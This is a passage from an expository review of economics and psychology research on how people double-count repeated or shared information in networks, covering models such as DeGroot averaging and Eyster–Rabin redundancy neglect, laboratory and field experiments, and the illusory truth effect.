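A person who receives very little attention can still have too much influence if he gives little in return. If everyone gives a central figure a weight of 1% and otherwise trusts only herself, while the central figure gives everyone else 1% in total, his influence is one half. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a row, and each gives 90% of her weight to the person in front and 10% to the person behind. If the person at the front gives the 90% to himself, his influence in a long row is about 8/9, although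 only one other person hears him directly. Golub and Jackson therefore give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. No small group may receive vastly more weight from the rest of society than it gives back, and small groups must give some minimum of attention to society at large.

The theorem depends heavily on the starting errors being independent and unbiased. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, calls the assumption of no bias "largely implausible" and drops it. In his model, people discuss many topics, learn the truth after each one, and give more weight to those whose opinions were close to it. Even so, the consensus is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, and with enough biased people it can be arbitrarily far from the truth. The bias in the starting opinions causes this failure more than double counting does.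 If all thousand employees start from a ledger that overstates the reserves by 5 million dollars, their consensus will be 5 million dollars too high whatever weights they use.

Golub and Jackson also assume that everyone starts with a signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines networks in which only some people do. A signal's weight then depends roughly on how much of the network is closer to its holder than to any other informed person, with well-connected people counting for more. A network that would be wise if everyone started with information may use only a fraction of the available signals.

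### Learning in sequence

In Eyster and Rabin's model, people speak in order, once each. Suppose the manager puts up a shared list and asks her staff to write down, one after another, how likely the supplier is to go bankrupt. Everyone has some private evidence and sees all the earlier entries. A naive reader thinks each entry reflects only its writer's private evidence, when the writer has also used the earlier entries. This mistake is called redundancy neglect.

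Let s₁ be the log-odds of bankruptcy that the first person's own evidence justifies, s₂ the second person's, and so on, starting from an even prior. Each naive person adds her own evidence to the log-odds of every entry above hers:

- Person 1 writes s₁.
- Person 2 writes s₂ + s₁, which is correct.
- Person 3 adds up both entries and her own evidence, and gets s₃ + s₂ + 2s₁.
- Person 4 adds up three entries and her own evidence, and gets s₄ + s₃ + 2s₂ + 4s₁.

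The fifth person counts the first signal eight times, and the sixth counts it sixteen times. A rational person on a list of rational people would take only the last entry, which already includes all the earlier evidence, and add her own signal.

Suppose each person's evidence is 65% reliable, and the first two people's evidence points to bankruptcy while everyone else's points to survival. The table compares what naive people write with what the evidence so far justifies.

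| Person | Own evidence | Naive probability of bankruptcy | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Bankruptcy | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 3 | Survival | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Survival | 0.922 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Survival | 0.993 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Survival | 0.99995 | 0.225 |

By the sixth entry, four of the six pieces of evidence favour survival, yet the group is practically certain of bankruptcy. Further evidence of the same strength can't correct the error. The first person's influence never shrinks as the list grows, because the first signal makes up half of the total weight in every entry from the second person's on. The second signal makes up a quarter in every entry from the third person's on, and so on.

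Naive inference is more damaging than an information cascade among rational people. If a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant, a rational observer may infer no more than two private signals in its favour, while Eyster and Rabin's naive observer infers a hundred. Rational people are also rarely both confident and wrong. Eyster and Rabin show that if a rational person starts out thinking two answers equally likely, the chance that she becomes at least 99% sure of the false one is at most 1 in 99, whatever she observes.

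Eyster and Rabin proved that a whole line of naive people always has some chance of becoming certain of a falsehood, even if private signals can be arbitrarily strong and everyone states an exact probability. In their simulated example, this happened about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, naive people put the true answer at 5% or less in 11% of cases, compared with 0.2% for rational people. Eyster and Rabin separately proved that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in that proof and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

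Because of the doubling, if a long line of naive people all give a claim a probability between 90% and 99%, the claim is probably false. Adding up so many favourable estimates should have taken them past 99% very quickly, so the later people must have had strong private evidence against the claim.

Seeing the list can even leave people worse off. When the penalty for being confidently wrong is much larger than the penalty for being slightly wrong, someone who ignores everything and always answers 50% does better in the long run than a naive reader of the list. If the penalty is the fourth power of the error, for example, always answering 50% incurs a penalty of 1/16 each time, while the naive reader's 11% chance of being completely wrong produces an average penalty of about 1/9. The list cannot make a rational person worse off, because she can always disregard what she doesn't need.

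Naive updating can fail even with unlimited private evidence. Eyster and Rabin consider three people who take turns forever and receive a new private signal each time. Any of them could learn the truth alone, but because each double-counts the other two, all three can become certain of the wrong answer. The weight of an early signal grows by a factor of about 1.6 per turn instead of 2, because each person recognises her own earlier contributions.

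These failures occur only when people see more than one predecessor. If each person sees only the entry just before hers and adds her own evidence to it, every signal counts once, even though she misunderstands where the entry came from. The model also assumes that people correctly account for information they know to be public. If everyone has read the same newspaper article, Eyster and Rabin's naive person realises that the others' views partly reflect it and doesn't count it again. Someone with persuasion bias in the broad sense might be swayed by the repetition anyway.

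Correcting for redundancy often means moving away from someone's opinion. Suppose the second and third people both saw the first entry but not each other's, and the fourth sees all three. The second and third entries each contain s₁, so the fourth person should add them and subtract the first entry, so that s₁ counts only once. Eyster and Rabin (2014), in *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, call this anti-imitation and show that rational people must do it in most natural situations where they don't observe each other in single file. They also show that rational people imitate at most one person on net, and here the fourth person's weights of +1, +1 and −1 add up to one. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) doubt that real people can discount so completely, for example when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant, stock or drug.

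### More connections, more mistakes

Few people see everything that came before them, so the number of connections matters. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, calculated that naive people are more likely to become certain of a falsehood on denser networks.

The reason becomes clear if everyone adds the log-odds of earlier entries at only a fraction q of their full value. A q of 1 gives the shared list, and smaller values roughly represent sparser networks. Each signal then has 1/(1 + q) times the influence of the one before it. In a long line, the signals' shares of the total influence are q/(1 + q), q/(1 + q)² and so on, and the squares of these shares add up to q/(q + 2). If the signals are normally distributed, the group's verdict is as reliable as one based on 1 + 2/q independent signals. The table assumes that a single person's signal favors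 the correct answer 65% of the time.

| Weight on each earlier entry (q) | Influence of the first person | Independent signals the verdict is worth | Chance of certainty in a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 4% |

When each person sees everyone earlier in the line, even an endless line of people provides only as much information as three independent signals. Weaker connections delay agreement, so more people contribute their own evidence before the group settles on an answer, but people near the front learn less from each other. In Dasaratha and He's experiment with lines of 40 people, the last eight gained about twice as much accuracy from others on sparse networks as on dense ones, but average accuracy over the whole line did not differ significantly.

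Separation between communities has a similar effect. Dasaratha and He found that when two groups mostly observe their own members, mixing them more makes a shared mistake more likely. Separation can also leave two groups disagreeing forever if people reveal only their choices and not how sure they are, however many of the other group's choices they see.

In both kinds of model, a group learns the truth only if nobody's influence stays large as the group grows. Many networks satisfy this condition in Golub and Jackson's setting, but Dasaratha and He report that almost all common models of social networks violate it in theirs. The results differ because early speakers on a list never hear the later ones, whereas in a repeated conversation the first person's opinion also changes. Dasaratha and He point to a 2018 model by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin, in which people make the same mistake about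 others' information but talk repeatedly, and learn correctly on most reasonable networks. Whether people speak once in sequence or repeatedly therefore seems to matter more than the exact form of the error. A committee that meets every week is closer to Golub and Jackson's model, while online reviews are closer to Eyster and Rabin's because early customers seldom return to revise their ratings.

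### Small departures from the rule

Golub and Jackson's result also requires everyone to follow the averaging rule. The sales representative who kept repeating 60 million dollars showed that one person who never listens can pull a small group to his number. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, point out that a single "bot" whose opinion never changes pulls everyone to that opinion in any finite connected network, however large. A tiny distortion in what people hear can be just as harmful. If everyone hears each opinion as slightly higher than it is, the error accumulates in every round and opinions rise without limit.

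Amir and colleagues propose ε-DeGroot, a small change to the DeGroot averaging rule. If a person's earlier opinion differs from the average of her neighbours' opinions by no more than a small amount ε, she keeps it. Otherwise she moves just far enough to be within ε of the average.

Suppose a long row of people all believe that the reserves are 32 million dollars, and each hears only her two neighbors. A bot at one end always reports 60 million. Under ordinary averaging, everyone eventually reaches 60 million. With an ε of 1 million, the four people nearest the bot settle at 50.4, 42.8, 37.2 and 33.6 million. The fifth hears an average of 32.8 million, which is within ε of her own 32 million, so she ignores it, and she and everyone beyond her stay at 32 million.

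Amir and colleagues prove that with a suitable ε, all but a limited number of people get close to the truth with high probability, even with a limited number of bots and distortions of up to 0.9ε in what everyone hears. People close to a bot may still be misled. The result holds if the number of neighbours per person has an upper limit and the number of people within reach grows slowly with each further step through the network. Many real social networks probably don't meet the second condition, because the number of people within reach multiplies with each step, so the proof does not cover them.

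### When the truth keeps changing

A company's reserves change every month, so old estimates gradually become misleading. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) studies people who estimate a changing quantity from a new private signal and their neighbours' recent estimates. The neighbours' estimates are correlated because they share some outdated information. To track the quantity, people have to filter out that information, which simple averaging doesn't do.

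Dasaratha and colleagues explain the filtering with an example in which nothing changes over time. Many media outlets hear one well-informed source and also gather their own evidence. The public hears only the outlets. Suppose the true reserves are 32 million dollars and the source says 40 million. Half the outlets have excellent evidence and give it a weight of 80%, leaving 20% for the source. The errors in their own evidence largely cancel out, so on average they report 33.6 million. The other half have weaker evidence, give it a weight of 50%, and report 36 million on average.

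A naive reader averages all the outlets and arrives at 34.8 million. A reader who knows how the outlets work can do better. The stronger outlets contain a fifth of the source's error and the weaker ones contain half of it, so she can make the error cancel by multiplying the stronger outlets' average by 5/3 and subtracting 2/3 of the weaker outlets' average:

(5 × 33.6 − 2 × 36) / 3 = 32

The negative weight is another case of anti-imitation. If the outlets all had evidence of the same quality, each would contain the same share of the source's error, and even a perfectly rational reader could not remove it.

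Dasaratha and colleagues find that when the truth changes over time, rational people in large networks learn almost as well as possible if each of them hears many neighbours with signals of different quality. Better signals can make the group less accurate if they make everyone's evidence alike. People who don't understand the correlations between their neighbours' opinions don't learn well, even when their neighbours are diverse. Having many people with equal influence, which is enough in Golub and Jackson's model, is not enough here.

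### Voters and a biased newspaper

Levy and Razin argued in 2015 that correlation neglect can improve elections, because the overconfidence it causes leads some voters to act on information when they would otherwise have followed their political preferences.

Suppose a government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and a report on it is right 65% of the time. Every voter hears the same report from three friends. Supporters, 55% of the electorate, vote for the government unless they think the probability that it is competent is below 0.2. Opponents, 35%, vote against it unless they think the probability is above 0.8. The remaining 10% are neutral and vote for the government only if they think it is more likely to be competent than incompetent. If everyone counts the report once, they put the probability at 0.65 after a good report and 0.35 after a bad one, and only the neutral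 voters change their vote in response. The government wins either way, so the election produces the right result, keeping a competent government or removing an incompetent one, half the time. If everyone counts the report three times, the estimates become 0.865 and 0.135. All voters then follow the report, and the result is right 65% of the time.

The benefit depends on how preferences are distributed. If there were as many supporters as opponents, the neutral voters would decide the election either way, and triple counting would change nothing. The benefit also depends on the report being honest.

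Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2019), in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, drop the assumption of honesty. In their model, a newspaper knows whether the government is competent and wants it to win the election either way. The newspaper chooses in advance how often to publish a favourable report in each case, and voters know this policy. Each voter combines the report with an independent private signal and tells her friends the resulting opinion. Her friends treat every opinion they hear as independent, so they count the report once for each person they hear from.

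The newspaper does best by always praising a competent government and by praising an incompetent one as often as it can without losing the voters' trust. If it praises an incompetent government with probability p, a favourable report multiplies the odds of competence by 1/p. A naive voter who has m opinions, her own included, counts the report m times and multiplies the odds by (1/p)^m. When the government is incompetent, the m private signals lower the odds. If each signal is right 65% of the time, the median voter's signals multiply her odds by about 0.743 each. Together, the report and the signals multiply the odds by (0.743/p)^m, so when m is large the newspaper can keep p at about 0.743.

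The table gives the highest p at which an incompetent government still wins after a favourable report. Voters support the government if they think the chance that it is competent is at least 50%, so they initially lean against it if their prior is 0.4 and towards it if their prior is 0.6.

| Opinions per voter | Naive, leaning against | Naive, leaning towards | Counting once, leaning against | Counting once, leaning towards |
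|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 20% | 46% |
| 10 | 71% | 77% | 3% | 8% |
| Very many | 74% | 74% | 0% | 0% |

If voters count the newspaper's report only once, having more friends gives them more private signals, which forces the newspaper to become honest. Denter and colleagues found that if voters are naive, having more friends makes the newspaper more biased when voters initially lean against the government and less biased when they initially lean towards it. The prior matters less as opinions accumulate, so both cases approach the same level of bias.

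The conclusion of Condorcet's jury theorem fails here, even though voters collectively have more than enough independent evidence to identify an incompetent government. Better private evidence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If each signal pointed the right way 90% of the time, the newspaper could still praise an incompetent government about 4% of the time. The newspaper benefits because voters pass on a single opinion that mixes its report with their own evidence. If friends reported the two separately, a voter could see that they had all read the same report.

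## Experiments on people who hear the same information twice, 2012 to 2020

The voters in the newspaper model couldn't tell how much of a friend's opinion came from the newspaper. Enke and Zimmermann gave their subjects a much easier problem. They told them exactly which information the reports shared, gave them everything they needed to separate it out, and paid them for accurate answers. Many subjects still counted the shared information more than once.

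### One shared signal in four reports

The subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn, had to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable signal of the true number. One group of subjects saw all four signals. The other group saw A's signal and the reports of three computer intermediaries, which averaged A's signal with B's, C's and D's respectively. Both groups had the same information, so they should have given the same answers.

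In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The group with the shared signal saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A subject could recover B's signal by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, which gives 9. The same steps give 10 for C and 0 for D, and the average of the four signals is again 7.75. A subject who simply averaged the four messages got 9.88, because this gave A's signal a weight of 5/8 and each of the others 1/8.

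A shorter way to the right answer is to add up the three intermediaries' reports, subtract A's signal and halve the result. This gives A's message a negative weight, although A is as reliable as the other computers. This is the anti-imitation that Eyster and Rabin's theory requires of rational people.

Averaging the messages wastes information. With weights of 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, the estimate is only as accurate as the average of 2.3 independent signals, when four were available. Averaging doesn't make estimates too high or too low in general, since A's signal is as likely to be above the truth as below it.

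Before starting, subjects had to pass a quiz in which they calculated some of the intermediaries' reports. They had up to five minutes for each of ten tasks and received no feedback. Enke and Zimmermann paid them for one randomly chosen task. The payment was €10 for an exact answer and fell with the square of the percentage error, reaching zero at 25%. Each group had 47 subjects at this level of pay and another 47 at three times as much. The table shows half of the tasks, with the two levels of pay combined.

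| True number | Correct estimate | Average of the messages with a shared signal | Median answer, independent signals | Median answer, shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 88 | 71.25 | 96.63 | 71.25 | 87.5 |
| 732 | 853.25 | 709.13 | 850 | 752 |
| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,200 |
| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,886 | 30,277 |

In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. Enke and Zimmermann scored all the answers for naivety, where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the messages. At normal pay, the median subject scored 0.68 with the shared signal and 0.05 with independent signals. Subjects with the shared signal earned about €2.70 less than the other group, a gap equal to nearly half of what an average subject earned for accuracy.

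In the first row of the table, the naive answer happens to be closer to the truth than the correct one. With only four noisy signals, this happens fairly often, which makes it hard to learn from experience that averaging the messages is a mistake.

Among subjects with the shared signal, scores clustered near 0 and near 1, a split that can't be seen from the medians. The proportion who got it right depends on how much random error one allows. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people, and only 17% of the subjects fell into a type that was consistently close to correct. The other 83% fell into a much more variable type with an average score of 0.79. By a looser standard, a median score within 0.25 of zero, nearly half of the participants in a later market version were correct.

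Subjects with better school grades and intelligence-test results double-counted less. Tripling the pay made people spend longer on the tasks, but the median double-counting score stayed at 0.65. In another group of 46 people, who could take as long as they liked over the instructions, the median was 0.24, although individual scores varied widely. The evidence therefore seems more reliable on the existence of the bias than on its exact size.

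### When people correct for the overlap

To avoid double counting, a person has to notice that the reports overlap, realise that the original signals can be recovered, and do the arithmetic. Enke and Zimmermann tested which of these steps people failed at.

The first simplified version of the problem had two computers and one intermediary. A subject might see A's signal of 12 and the intermediary's report of 10.5, the average of A's and B's signals. The bias disappeared, with a median score of zero. But this version was extremely easy, because the intermediary's report was already the correct estimate.

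Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but added more messages. In the same example, subjects would see 12 from computer A, 12 from an intermediary, 10.5 from a second intermediary, and 11.25 from a third, an average in which A's signal had a weight of three quarters. The extra messages contained no new information and made the arithmetic no harder, and the correct estimate was still 10.5 and still on the screen. But naivety rose by 0.34 on average, about as much as the shared signal had raised it in the main experiment.

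Drawing attention to the overlap sharply reduced double-counting even in the full version. When 47 subjects alternated between tasks with independent signals and tasks with a shared one, the median score fell to 0.02. Another group received a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did, and scored 0.09. A third group, advised to work out the average of the computers' signals, scored 0.00. None of these groups was given a formula, so most subjects could evidently do the calculation once they saw it was needed.

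People can correct for a distortion in each report and still miss the overlap between reports. When Enke and Zimmermann had the intermediaries pass on independent signals multiplied by 1.5, nearly everyone corrected for it. In another version, machines added a known constant to each report that contained A's signal. Subjects typically subtracted the constant and then double-counted A's signal in what remained. These results are evidence against the simpler explanation that people take whatever numbers they see at face value. People may miss the overlap because it only appears when they compare the reports.

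Enke and Zimmermann tested whether a market would correct the error, since people who understand the overlap can profit from those who don't. They had 288 people trade in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each asset's value was the true number from one of the ten tasks, which everyone learned after each round of trading. For the asset worth 10,000, the median price was 7,575 when traders had independent signals and 6,250 when they had a shared one. Prices showed no sign of improving over ten rounds.

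The traders who got the estimate right didn't trade enough to correct prices. In rounds when the shared signal made assets too cheap, these traders ended up with only about half of the assets. But the rules also limited their influence on prices, since nobody could both buy and sell, and each buyer could afford only a few assets. Prices might be more accurate in a real market where well-informed traders have more money.

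### Who gains influence in a group of four

In those experiments, computers mixed the signals according to a published rule. When other people do the mixing, a subject also has to think about how those people reason. Corazzini et al. and Brandts et al. independently tested the 2003 theory in this setting and reached different conclusions about who gains influence.

Brandts and colleagues divided 144 students in Barcelona into groups of four. Each person received a noisy private signal of a target number and then entered an estimate in each of 16 rounds, seeing some of the others' estimates after every round. Each group repeated this for four target numbers. A diagram of the network was always visible, and subjects wrote down every estimate they saw, so they didn't have to rely on memory. For each target, subjects earned €4 minus half a cent times the squared error of their estimate in one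 randomly chosen round.

Twenty groups used the balanced circle described earlier, in which naive and rational people should both give every signal a weight of 25%. The estimated weights were between 19% and 29%, and the differences from 25% were not statistically significant. The other 16 groups used the unbalanced network in which the 2003 model predicts weights from 7% to 38%. Their estimated weights were very close to those predictions.

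Corazzini and colleagues used a different unbalanced network. Everyone hears her own opinion, person 1 also hears person 4, person 2 hears person 1, person 3 hears 1 and 2, and person 4 hears 1 and 3. Person 1 therefore has three listeners but hears only one other person. Person 4 hears two people but has only one listener, though an influential one. In a 2010 working paper, they concluded that the people who heard the most others had the most influence. In the version published in 2012, they made the weaker claim that both listening and being heard increase a person's influence.

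Brandts and colleagues then ran this second network with their own procedures and 76 students in Valencia. The table shows the weight of each person's signal in both networks. The correct weight is always 25%.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network of Brandts and colleagues** | | | | |
| 2003 model | 38% | 7% | 19% | 36% |
| Measured by Brandts and colleagues | 36% | 7% | 22% | 34% |
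| **Network of Corazzini and colleagues** | | | | |
| 2003 model | 42% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Measured by Corazzini and colleagues | 27% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| Measured by Brandts and colleagues | 46% | 3% | 21% | 29% |

The same network produced very different weights in the two laboratories, so its shape can't explain the disagreement, but the tasks also differed. As Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) note in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, the subjects of Corazzini and colleagues had to estimate the average of the four starting signals. Anyone who thinks about that task will see that they need all four signals, and that a person who hears many others has probably collected more of them. In the experiment by Brandts and colleagues, subjects had to estimate a separate number that even a perfect average would usually miss, and they didn't know how noisy the signals were.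 Brandts and colleagues suggest that this made the task harder and the rewards less clear, so their subjects fell back on a simple rule.

The rewards for correcting for repeated information were very small. For one target of 81.4, the four signals averaged 80.4, while the 2003 model predicts a consensus of 76.3 in the first unbalanced network. The correct average would have earned about €3.99 and the biased consensus about €3.87, so a subject who worked out the whole network would have gained about 12 cents.

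The weights that Corazzini and colleagues measured are also closer to 25% each than to the 2003 prediction, although they differ significantly from equality. Their subjects may have partly corrected for repetition by giving more weight to people who heard more. This would fit the experiments in Bonn, where people corrected more when the task directed them to the original signals. This explanation remains a conjecture, because neither team varied the task while keeping everything else the same.

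These experiments also support the 2003 model less precisely than the close match suggests. Brandts and colleagues collected thousands of estimates, but used only eight target numbers, with the same private signals in every group that had the same target. The standard errors of the weights in the unbalanced networks are about 5 to 8 percentage points. Groups moved towards agreement, but the four members never all finished with identical estimates. Brandts and colleagues also mention other evidence that listening to more people can increase influence.

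### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tried to estimate how many people are naive. They ran their experiment with 665 people in Indian villages in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017. They put subjects in networks of seven and asked them a question with two possible answers. Each person received a private signal and made a guess, then saw her neighbours' guesses and guessed again over several rounds. Since each guess had to be one of the two answers rather than an average, a DeGroot learner would adopt the majority answer from the previous round.

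Chandrasekhar and colleagues designed the networks so that Bayesian and DeGroot learners would behave differently. One useful feature is a clan, their term for a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. Three friends who all hear each other, and who each hear one outsider, form a clan. If all three are DeGroot learners and make the same wrong guess in some round, they will keep that guess forever, because each hears two friends support it and only one outsider who might disagree. A Bayesian would realise that her friends are mostly repeating themselves, while the outsider may have learned something from the rest of the network.

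The table shows how often subjects behaved in four ways that Chandrasekhar and colleagues considered inconsistent with Bayesian learning.

| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a clan's wrong guess when a Bayesian would change it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Not copying a neighbour who hears everyone the subject hears | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to neighbours after learning which answer most of the signals favoured | 94.5% | 60.0% |
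| Reacting to a neighbour who hears nobody the subject doesn't also hear | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The first two kinds of behaviour are mistakes if everyone is Bayesian and knows that everyone else is, but a sophisticated villager who suspected her neighbours of naivety might have good reason not to copy them. The last two are better evidence because they are mistakes even when some neighbours are naive. In *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) showed that copying is optimal only under a stronger condition than the original paper stated, so some subjects who didn't copy may have been right.

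Chandrasekhar and colleagues also fitted a model in which every person is either Bayesian or DeGroot, and the Bayesians know how common each type is. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers could all have been DeGroot, and the Bayesian share among students could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The difference between the groups is not quite significant at the 5% level, though the table shows a clear difference in behaviour. The groups differed in schooling, country, year and much else, so the comparison can't show that education made people more careful.

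The Bayesian model has to assume that people don't allow for each other's mistakes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated that fitting a standard model in which they do would take 4.5 hours of computing for networks of three people and about 377 million years for networks of seven. People don't need to solve a researcher's estimation problem to make a sensible guess, but the increase shows how quickly the reasoning gets more complicated. It also fits an earlier experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv (2005), in which people in networks of three behaved consistently with Bayesian learning.

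A model with only two types can't describe someone who roughly corrects for repeated information. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel looked for such corrections in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (2020), where subjects again made repeated guesses about a question with two answers. They varied the network and how much subjects knew about it. Knowing more about the network affected how often subjects guessed correctly, which the DeGroot rule can't explain because a DeGroot learner doesn't use such knowledge. Subjects gave less weight to neighbours whose guesses were correlated, but their adjustment was cruder than a Bayesian's.

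In a field experiment, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl compared the DeGroot rule with a model in which people pass on the name of the original source along with the information. Enke and Zimmermann list an early version of that work among the studies whose results fit correlation neglect less well. This may be because people outside the laboratory often keep track of where information came from, which subjects in most network experiments had no way to communicate.

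### People who guess in sequence

Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker tested redundancy neglect in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*. Each participant received a private number and had to estimate the sum of her number and the numbers of everyone before her. She could see the earlier participants' estimates but not their numbers.

When participants moved one at a time, the correct method was to add their own number to the most recent entry. If the first three private numbers are 5, −2 and 4, the correct entries are 5, 3 and 7. A third participant who neglects redundancy adds both earlier entries to her own number, which counts the 5 twice and gives 12. Most participants used the correct method, so people do discount redundancy in this condition, but the errors of the minority made later entries somewhat too extreme.

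Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker also had people move four at a time. The first four could only enter their own numbers, and each of the next four should have added those four numbers to her own. A ninth participant then saw four new entries, each of which included the first four numbers. To count everything once, she had to add the four new entries to her own number and subtract the first four entries three times. Adding all eight earlier entries to her own number would count the first four numbers five times.

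Few participants made the necessary subtraction, so estimates became far too extreme. On average, participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone before them, a possibility that the theory in the previous section allowed for.

The difference between the two conditions is informative because recognising that an entry includes earlier entries helps in both. Someone who recognised this could ignore all but the last entry when people moved one at a time, but had to subtract accurate numbers when they moved in fours. People may find it natural to ignore a redundant report but odd to subtract an accurate one. The two-computer version in Bonn was easy in the same way as the one-at-a-time condition, since subjects could ignore A's signal and copy the intermediary.

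### From numbers to newspaper articles

Enke and Zimmermann also ran an experiment with real news reports, in which 151 people estimated how much the German economy would grow in 2012. One group read an April article in which several research institutes jointly forecast growth of 0.9%. The other group read both that article and one from March, in which one of the same institutes forecast 1.3%. The April article named the participating institutes, so a careful reader could see that the joint forecast already took the March one into account.

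The median estimate was 0.82% in the first group and 1.10% in the second. The second figure is the average of the two published forecasts. The difference between the groups was highly significant, even though subjects selected for payment could earn up to €10 for an accurate estimate.

Enke and Zimmermann checked whether the second group had good reasons for its answer. Some readers could have suspected that the joint forecast gave the institute too little weight, but only 7 of the 56 people asked said so, and the effect remained among the 23 who explicitly said they had no such suspicion. Readers could also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't include a useless article. To test this, Enke and Zimmermann gave another 59 people a second question, about the labour market, which the March article helped to answer. These people's growth estimates were almost the same as the second group's.

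Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing repeated verbal arguments, though nobody in it heard the same argument from several people. The articles gave a few reasons, such as an improving world economy, but the March forecast appeared only once by itself and once as part of a joint figure. In the other experiments, subjects exchanged only numbers or guesses, with no explanation.

The experiments show that many people double-count shared information even when they know how it reached them. They do so less when there are few reports or when something draws their attention to the overlap. It is harder to say whether the same holds for arguments, because the subjects in Bonn had a diagram of the overlap, while the reasons people give can either reveal a shared source or disguise it.

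## How people judge repeated claims and shared sources, 1977 to 2022

Psychologists tested repetition with ordinary sentences decades before economists tested it with numbers. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rate a statement as truer if they have read it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. It is a very simple case of people treating repetition as evidence, because they only see the same sentence again and nobody in the experiment claims to have confirmed it.

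### Why a familiar statement seems true

Experiments on the effect usually begin by showing people a list of trivia statements, some true and some false. After a delay of minutes to weeks, the same people rate the truth of a second set of statements, some repeated from the first list and some new. The experimenters vary the first list so that each statement is repeated for some people and new for others. If repeated statements get higher ratings on average, repetition must be the reason.

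Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010 and found that repetition moderately increased how true people judged claims to be. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised people's truth ratings of false statements even when they knew the correct facts, so the effect is not limited to obscure trivia.

The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily the mind processes something. A sentence is easier to read the second time, the ease feels like familiarity, and people take familiarity as a sign of truth. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, point to experiments that made statements easier to process without repeating them. People were more likely to accept a saying if it rhymed, or a statement if its print colour made it easy to read. Neither rhyme nor print colour is evidence that a claim is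 true, so it is hard to explain these results as reasoning about sources.

In daily life, familiarity is a reasonable cue that a claim is true. For example, a country has one capital and many other cities, so people hear the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Familiarity is a poor cue when someone else chooses which claims to repeat.

Roggeveen and Johar, two marketing researchers, tested this familiarity account, which they said had strong support in earlier research, against a rival one. In the rival account, people who encounter a statement again assume it came from a different source the second time, and they believe it more because several sources seem to endorse it. The difference matters because only the rival account involves a mistake about where information came from.

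### Several arguments from one speaker or several

If people reason about sources, it should matter who presents an argument. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty tested this in 1981 with arguments for comprehensive exams at the participants' own university. Three arguments persuaded students more when three people gave one each than when one person gave all three. According to Weaver and colleagues, students who read three arguments from one fellow student were no more persuaded than those who read a single argument.

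Harkins and Petty proposed that people think longer about a message when it comes from several sources. Longer thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so, whereas someone who merely counted supporters would be swayed by either. People did this extra thinking only when the experimenters' descriptions led them to believe that the speakers were independent or had different perspectives.

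These results are fairly encouraging, because people gained from hearing several speakers only when the speakers were likely to have something different to offer. But the arguments were all different, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people judge one argument repeated three times.

### One voice that sounds like many

Weaver and colleagues studied how common an opinion seems after one person has repeated it. In their first experiment, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one comment in favour, and others read three, either from three homeowners or all from the same man. The students then estimated how many homeowners in the state supported the policy. The table shows the average estimates in this experiment and three others.

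| Group whose opinion people estimated | One statement | Three statements by one person | Three statements by three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey homeowners | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| New Jersey homeowners, second experiment | 60% | 67% | not tested |
| Invented Belgian party, identical copies | 38% | 44% | not tested |
| Invented Belgian party, reworded statements | 43% | 63% | not tested |
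| US Republican Party, reworded statements | 43% | 39% | not tested |

Weaver and colleagues report that one person repeating an opinion three times was on average 90% as influential as three people stating it once each. This figure can mislead because a single statement also scores high by the same measure. In the first row, the estimate was 57 after one statement, 66 after Jim made it three times, and 72 after three people made it once each. Jim's 66 is about 90% of 72, but 57 is already 79% of it. It is more useful to compare the increases over a single statement, which were 15 points for three people and 9 for Jim alone, or about 60% as much.

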